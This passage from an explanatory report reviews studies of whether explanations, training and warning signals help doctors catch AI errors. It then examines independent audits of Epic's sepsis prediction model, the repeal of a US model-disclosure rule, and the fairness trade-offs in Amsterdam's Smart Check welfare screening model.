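Explanations were more successful when they gave doctors something they could judge with their medical knowledge, such as a named sign or a line of argument, than when they used heat maps or long lists of alternatives. The review found a similar pattern across 51 studies. Explanations that used medical concepts or comparable examples improved clinicians' decisions in several studies, while heat maps and similar methods more often improved their opinion of the system. But heat maps were by far the most common method, and the evidence for the successful alternatives comes from few studies.

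Most of this research doesn't test whether doctors catch errors. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results by what each study had measured:

| What the study measured | Studies | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

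Two of the six studies found a safety benefit, and both aimed to reduce over-reliance. One deliberately added friction to using the system, and the other gave clinicians contrasting explanations to weigh up. A third study found no effect, and a fourth had mixed results because explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong predictions. The remaining two found harm. In one, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, on breast cancer, more detailed explanations made the 28 clinicians less accurate.

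The review probably overcounts the benefits for diagnostic decisions. It cites the neurosurgeons as a positive result because their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the AI's predictions before any explanation appeared. The evidence is also poor, since about two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias.

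In one of the stronger studies, 45 doctors in a working emergency department received predictions with heat maps while they treated patients. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. Doctors who ignore a system get no benefit from it, even though its errors can't mislead them. In another of the stronger studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood what they were shown, which is a reason not to ask clinicians whether an explanation is clear.

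The difference between improving doctors' accuracy and helping them catch the system's errors matters most to a hospital when the model is worse than expected. An explanation that mainly persuades doctors to follow the system will help while the system is right, but do harm if a new scanner or a new group of patients makes it wrong. Doctors' average accuracy with a good model won't show whether an explanation helps them catch errors or mainly persuades them to agree.

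### Doctors trained to use language models

Training might help where explanations do not, by teaching doctors when to doubt an AI system. Three randomised trials from Lahore, Pakistan, studied doctors who had completed courses on AI. All three used written vignettes. Expert graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses the doctor considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

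*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty doctors trained to use language models had 75 minutes to work through up to six case vignettes. All could use their usual resources, and one group could also use a language model. Among the 58 who finished, average scores were 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, a gap of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they either rejected some of its good advice or failed to get its best answers.

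*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the second trial, which tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for six vignettes, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

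The average understates the effect on individual cases. If the whole loss came from the three vignettes with planted errors, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The doctors did not have to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The loss may therefore have been even larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

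The third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a warning signal. In it, 72 trained doctors worked through six vignettes with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the six recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

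The explanations in the earlier studies, such as heat maps and lines of reasoning, came from the system being checked. The traffic light adds outside information because its colour is based on three other models' assessments of the system's answer. It also shows doctors which recommendations to check, so they don't have to be equally suspicious of all of them. Doctors who saw the colour also saw the benchmark figure, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

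The signal may not work as well on errors that a model makes by itself. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so the three checking models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Language models learn from much of the same text, and all of them could repeat a mistake that is common in it. The light would then be green on a wrong answer, and a doctor who had come to rely on it might check less than before.

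### What the training contributed

None of the three trials measures the effect of training, because every doctor in them was trained. The first tests what a language model adds for trained doctors, the second how wrong advice affects them, and the third what a warning signal adds. It is therefore unknown whether untrained doctors would have lost 5, 14 or 30 points to the planted errors in the second trial.

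For comparison, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a US trial in which doctors received no training. The 50 doctors had an hour to complete up to six vignettes, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had carefully refined. Goh and colleagues suggest that teaching doctors to write better prompts might improve their results.

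It is tempting to credit the gap between 2 points and 27.5 to the training in Lahore, but too much else was different:

| | United States | Lahore, first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2023 | December 2024–May 2025 |
| AI training | None provided | Everyone, in both groups |
| Time for the vignettes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without a language model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
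| Score with a language model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points | 27.5 points |

Without a language model, the American doctors already scored 74% using their usual resources, so they had far less room to improve than the doctors in Lahore. With a language model, the two groups scored within a few points of each other. We would expect this if the model raised weaker answers to about the highest level its users could reach, with or without a course, but it is also compatible with a large effect of training. The American trial offers a weak clue on this question. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month appeared to gain 5 points from GPT-4, while less frequent users appeared to gain none, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the groups really differed.

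To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise when doctors take it. Half would take the course before the test and half after it, and all would receive a mixture of right and wrong advice. The researchers would count how often each group rejected the right advice and how often it rejected the wrong advice. Average scores would not be enough, because a course could simply make doctors more suspicious. They would then reject more of both kinds and could do worse overall, like Ben in the invented example.

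### Whether the second trial shows a bias towards machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the claim that the second trial demonstrates automation bias. They argue that it shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, because people given a misleading hint do worse than people given a helpful one, and a colleague or a textbook might have misled a doctor just as badly.

The objection is right about what the trial can establish. Both groups received advice from ChatGPT, and only its correctness differed. Nobody received the same wrong advice from a human, so the trial can't show whether doctors trusted the advice more because it came from an AI. The scores also can't show whether doctors failed to check the advice, as automation bias implies, because a doctor who examined a wrong recommendation carefully and found it convincing would lose the same points as one who copied it without checking.

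Another weakness of the second trial is that it had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that right ones would have given. In the first trial, trained doctors without a language model averaged 42.6%, well below the 73.3% of those who received planted errors in the second. This comparison is rough because the trials tested different doctors, but advice that was wrong half the time may still have been better than none.

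Researchers could test whether doctors trust AI too much by giving them identical wrong advice about the same patient and telling half that it came from ChatGPT and half that it came from a colleague. Such an experiment is practical, since Jabbour and colleagues already included advice from a hypothetical colleague in one of their vignettes. If doctors do trust AI too much, a course on its faults might help. If they are poor at detecting plausible errors from anyone, it would make more sense to improve the advice or add an independent check, as the third trial did.

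The objection makes little difference to the decision whether to adopt a system, though. Trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice still did worse when it was wrong, so a hospital can't count on doctors to catch a model's errors. A faulty model can also give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it, while a mistaken colleague reaches only a few.

### How far experience protects

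To test whether experience helps doctors resist an AI system's errors, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists with different amounts of experience to read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. The most experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions better than the others did, but the suggestions still made them much less accurate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also describes a sharp fall in accuracy when mammogram readers received incorrect suggestions. He treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that needs confirming, since readers may behave differently when a real patient is waiting for the result.

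In the other trials too, experience gave only partial protection. The radiologists in the step-by-step group followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, although the study's participants averaged more than a decade of medical practice. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of the technique gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used it tended to do worse with them. The second melanoma study found no such link, but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist, while the first measured it by how often clinicians said they used the technique.

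Doctors may also lose skill if they rely on an AI system for long enough. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a safeguard that depends on doctors noticing errors would weaken as they get used to the system.

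## A sepsis warning system audited after hospitals had adopted it

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the early symptoms are vague, and doctors can struggle to tell who can go home with tablets and who needs intensive care.

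In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of sepsis earlier. The model uses data in a patient's electronic record to recalculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score represents the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by their hospital. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

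Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model. It came with Epic's record software, so they did not have to connect a separate product. That software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and its documentation reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. For about three years, hospitals had little other evidence of how well the model worked.

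### The first independent results

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the score at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, using the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers described this as the first independent validation of the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

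No single test confirms sepsis, so the researchers had to choose a definition. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

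The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of pure chance. At a threshold of 6, the published figures work out as follows:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the alerts were correct. A nurse who checked each patient only at the first alert would examine about eight patients for every one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would not set off an alert in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that staff who checked patients again at every alert would make 109 checks for each case that developed within four hours. It also reports 15 patients per case for first alerts, but the published counts give about eight.

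Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics promptly anyway. An early warning might have helped the other 183, but the model produced about 38 alerts, counting those for all patients, for every one of them.

### What the auditors could see

Michigan Medicine could run this test because it had both the model's scores and its own records of what happened to the patients. The researchers could apply a standard definition of sepsis to those records and compare the time of onset with the times of the scores. The audit needed only the model's outputs and good outcome data. A hospital that used the alerts but kept no usable record of the scores could not have done it.

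The researchers could not examine the 405,000 patient encounters Epic had used to train the model, which came from three organisations that Epic has not named. The model's full calculation was not public either, so outside researchers could not check it, even if a hospital's administrators could look it up. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the researchers were concerned about the model's opacity, while Epic said its customers had "complete transparency".

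The first version was a form of logistic regression, which is mathematically much simpler than a neural network, and it was hard to inspect only because it was secret. Its inputs included antibiotics. If the weights had been public, a doctor reading them might have asked why a tool for predicting sepsis used the treatment for sepsis, much as the Pittsburgh team questioned the asthma rule.

Epic's documentation helped explain the gap between its figures and Michigan's. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan team, says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model so learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what the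 model should predict.

### How a score can follow the doctors

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and at 10:20 the model's score rises above the threshold. At 10:55, the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A study that counts every prediction made before 10:55 will credit the model with a 35-minute warning, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs include information about the answer, in this case the antibiotic order.

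In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

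The researchers then scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

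An AUROC of 0.87 would place the model among the better clinical tools, while 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Of the alerts issued before clinicians acted, 5% were correct. Picking patients at random would have done about as well, because about 5% of all stays involved sepsis.

Leakage may not account for the whole fall in performance, because leaving out later predictions also leaves the model with less data about each patient. A lactate order also doesn't prove that a doctor suspects sepsis. But whatever the reason for the fall, the model did not provide the warning at the early stage when the hospital needs it.

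The choice of which predictions to count can also lead two studies of the same model to different results. Tarabichi and colleagues in Cleveland found that the model caught about as many cases as Epic claimed. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Singh suggests that Tarabichi's team counted predictions made after patients had developed sepsis, when antibiotics had already raised the score.

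Results from one hospital may not apply to another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so it was least reliable in the hospitals that had the most to gain from it. Its behaviour also changed over time. Michigan Medicine reports that alerts jumped across 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

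### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model could detect sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did, and that it was meant to find patients they might otherwise miss. The spokesperson argued that it would probably have found 183 such patients at Michigan. Epic also objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold.

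The point about the 183 patients is fair, since a hospital might accept 38 alerts to treat one neglected case of sepsis sooner. The objection about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's threshold of 6 is within the range Epic suggests, and raising it would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Kamran and colleagues' later results make the claimed four-hour head start hard to believe for Michigan's patients.

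In November 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. It is more complicated than the first version and still uses medication as an input.

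Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own past data and was using it for live alerts. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
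|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before patients met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients to check per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

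The second row shows a real improvement. The AUROC barely falls when the researchers exclude predictions made after clinicians suspected sepsis, so the new version seems to identify patients with sepsis before clinicians do. Its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The researchers ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the new one performed better at every site.

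It still produces many false alerts, and the average doesn't show how often staff would see them. A stay counts as a success if the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis, perhaps days ahead. If each high score is judged on whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts per case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a wider gap for the same version, with an AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for individual predictions. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the workload, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

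The last row of the table concerns patients the study excluded. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out those who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of cases. If those cases count as missed, the model warned of about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that no tool could have given useful warning.

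Live use may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the case it predicted. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. A silent test of both versions would have avoided the problem, but it was no longer possible because the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

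By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

### Whether a warning saves lives

None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients do better. The evidence on patient outcomes is stronger for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, because its developers studied what happened to patients at five hospitals while staff were using it (Adams et al., 2022). When TREWS raised an alert, a clinician could examine the patient and confirm in the software that sepsis was likely.

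The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of nearly a fifth.

This prospective study followed patients while TREWS was in live use and measured deaths directly, but it did not randomly assign patients to a quick response. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is well staffed, or because the patient has clear symptoms that any doctor would have treated promptly. Either could improve survival even if TREWS had no effect. The researchers could adjust for what the records contained, such as how ill a patient was, but not for how busy the nurses were.

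Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so the result concerns how quickly staff responded to TREWS. It does not show how many patients would have died if the hospitals had never installed the system. A randomised trial could answer that question by showing staff the alerts for some patients and hiding them for others.

The Cleveland researchers ran a trial of this kind with Epic's first version in an emergency department. Patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts. Even a mediocre predictor can apparently help if the right people see its alerts and act on them, although faster antibiotics are weaker evidence of benefit than fewer deaths. At another hospital, the death rate among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the model was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison,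 so other changes at the hospital could explain the fall.

### A disclosure rule and its removal

Epic's customers had to rely on whatever the company chose to tell them. In January 2024, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) published a rule, known as HTI-1, that set a minimum for what makers of certified health record software must tell their customers. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

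HTI-1 requires developers to give users a standard set of facts about any predictive tool they supply as part of the certified software. These "source attributes" include the tool's purpose, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC calls this set of facts a "model card". Developers also have to manage the tool's risks and review the information every year.

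The rule does not set a minimum accuracy or require an independent check of the figures. A model card for Epic's first version could truthfully have reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. It would have been useful mainly to a reader who noticed that antibiotics were an input or asked how Epic had defined sepsis. A member of a hospital committee choosing a tool is more likely to do this than a nurse answering an alert.

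In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model card as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC said the model card had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

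ONC withdrew much of this proposal but still removed the model card requirement. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule drops every source attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so HTI-1's disclosure requirement will have lasted less than three years from publication. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that ONC expects the whole package to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs.

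Developers may still disclose the same facts voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that some tools remain subject to Food and Drug Administration requirements and anti-discrimination laws. During the consultation, commenters warned that deregulation would move work from developers to hospitals, which would have to check the software themselves and negotiate for features they used to get automatically.

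ONC is right that nobody had shown that model cards help patients. But the requirement was less than three years old, and the sepsis case suggests that it would help by making audits easier, which a study of individual clinicians' decisions would not detect. Removing the requirement makes hospitals more dependent on their own tests.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

Many hospitals don't test the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "yes"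 could mean anything from a full study like Michigan's to a brief look at the alerts.

The second version of Epic's system shows why the other 39% of hospitals, which don't test locally, are taking a risk. It caught 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases, and the software would not have alerted staff to the problem. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test locally. A small hospital with little money and no data scientists is therefore more likely to rely on the vendor's figures, which the certification rules no longer require the vendor to provide from the end of 2026.

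## Amsterdam's readable and audited welfare model, and the pilot that ended it

Amsterdam built its own model, called Smart Check, to screen welfare applications. The city could therefore inspect the calculation, the training data and the results, whereas hospitals that buy a prediction tool depend on what its maker tells them. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

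Earlier Dutch systems had done serious harm. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) recounts how the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal put families into debt and led the government to resign in 2021. Rotterdam also gave up a welfare model, which journalists found to be biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers.

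Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. In more than half of cases, they find no wrongdoing. But missing an error can also harm applicants, who have to repay any excess they receive. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people out of such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

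### How the model scored an application

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, the type of readable model that grew out of the pneumonia research. In these models, each input adds or subtracts points according to a curve. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare claims and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

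The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to recognise applications that were "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a journalists' audit, explains that the model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. A flag meant that staff should take a closer look, not that the application was rejected.

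In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) question how readable the model was. The city could see how many points each input contributed, but the points came from a statistical procedure that even experts may find hard to follow. They argue that the city could therefore justify a flag only in statistical terms, which would not help an applicant challenge it. They also found no explanation of why the city had not considered simpler rules. All three have roles at Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms.

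Their criticism goes a little too far, since a person can check a curve without understanding the training that produced it. But the curve shows only how many points the model assigns to an input, not whether those points are justified. The Pittsburgh doctors knew enough medicine to doubt that asthma protects people from pneumonia. It is harder to tell whether applicants with many past addresses are more likely to make a mistake, or whether earlier investigators were just more suspicious of people who moved often.

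No curve could directly show bias by nationality either, because nationality wasn't an input. But other inputs can be correlated with nationality, so the city had to compare the model's results for different groups of applicants to find such a bias.

### The safeguards and the people who objected

Amsterdam took most of the precautions that guides to responsible AI recommend. It had even written one of these guides, *The Fairness Handbook*, in 2022, as *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, notes. For Smart Check, the city:

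- assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, both before and during the pilot
- tested the model for bias, and ran the same test on its caseworkers' decisions
- consulted its data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project
- trained staff to use the output and wrote instructions to discourage automation bias
- published an entry in the government's Algorithm Register and told applicants about the model on the application form.

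Applicants could also opt out, but nobody did, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis of risk profiling. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies the city consulted.

The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One employee went through six questions to check whether the application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. One of the six questions was whether the three inputs that mattered most to the score clearly pointed to an unlawful claim, so the city used the model's readability in daily work. Other questions covered the applicant's income, assets and residence status.

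These steps also mattered legally. EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on profiling, and in 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to a credit score that banks almost always followed. Çapkurt thinks Smart Check was probably lawful on this point because staff had real discretion to disagree with it.

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council called on the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control,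 and it thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city responded by removing age and reducing the number of inputs, but it went ahead with the model. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, told Guo and colleagues that everyone on the council had opposed it. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that any version would have won the council's support, because its members feared another scandal.

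Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city on its AI systems, objected to the model in principle, questioning whether a government may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He also warned that correcting the model for one characteristic would not make it fair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. In November 2023, he advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model.

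### Different measures of the same bias

Testing a model for bias requires deciding what equal treatment means. The table shows how the first version of Smart Check treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The first three rows follow directly from the rates Lighthouse Reports published, and the last two can be calculated from its false positive rates.

| Per 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
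|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04 | 34.58 |
| Of these, rightly flagged | 35.36 | 20.88 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 17.68 | 13.70 |
| Worth investigating but not flagged | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Not worth investigating and not flagged | 22.6 | 39.3 |

Each measure of fairness divides these numbers differently:

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | How many applicants does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
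| False positive share | How many applicants does it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of those not worth investigating, how many does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many are not worth investigating? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. For example, a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a similar Dutch applicant. This is the false positive rate. The last measure, the false discovery rate, was worse for Dutch applicants, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be wrong. People could therefore use the same flags to defend or attack the model, depending on which measure they quoted.

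The conflict arises because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of applicants who were worth investigating. According to the city's labels, it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If *p* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and TPR the hit rate (the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags), the false discovery rate is:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(1-p)\times\text{FPR}}{(1-p)\times\text{FPR} + p\times\text{TPR}}$$

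A model can have the same error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, yet its flags can be less reliable for Dutch applicants. For example, with a 60% hit rate and a 30% false positive rate in both groups, a model would flag 36 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 12 wrongly, so 25% of its flags would be wrong. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, it would flag about 28 correctly and 16 wrongly, so 36% of those flags would be wrong.

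A developer could make both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate equal for the two groups, but only by making the hit rates unequal. With these base rates, a model that caught 60% of the Dutch cases worth investigating could catch only 36% of the non-Dutch ones. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would avoid this trade-off, because both rates would be zero for both groups.

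The formula rules out equality on all of these measures at once, but a model that is unfair on several of them can still improve on more than one. Lighthouse Reports overstates this conflict when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that unjustified investigations do the most harm to applicants, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because reviewers only have to check the applications the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know which unflagged applications were in order.

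But equal false positive shares can hide unequal treatment of people who did nothing wrong. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70% to match the Dutch share. Only about 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so those applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

All of these measures also depend on the city's labels being correct. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If past investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the 60% base rate is too high and some of the flags counted as correct were wrong.

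### A test without consequences, and a correction

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. This resembled a silent test, except that the applications were no longer new.

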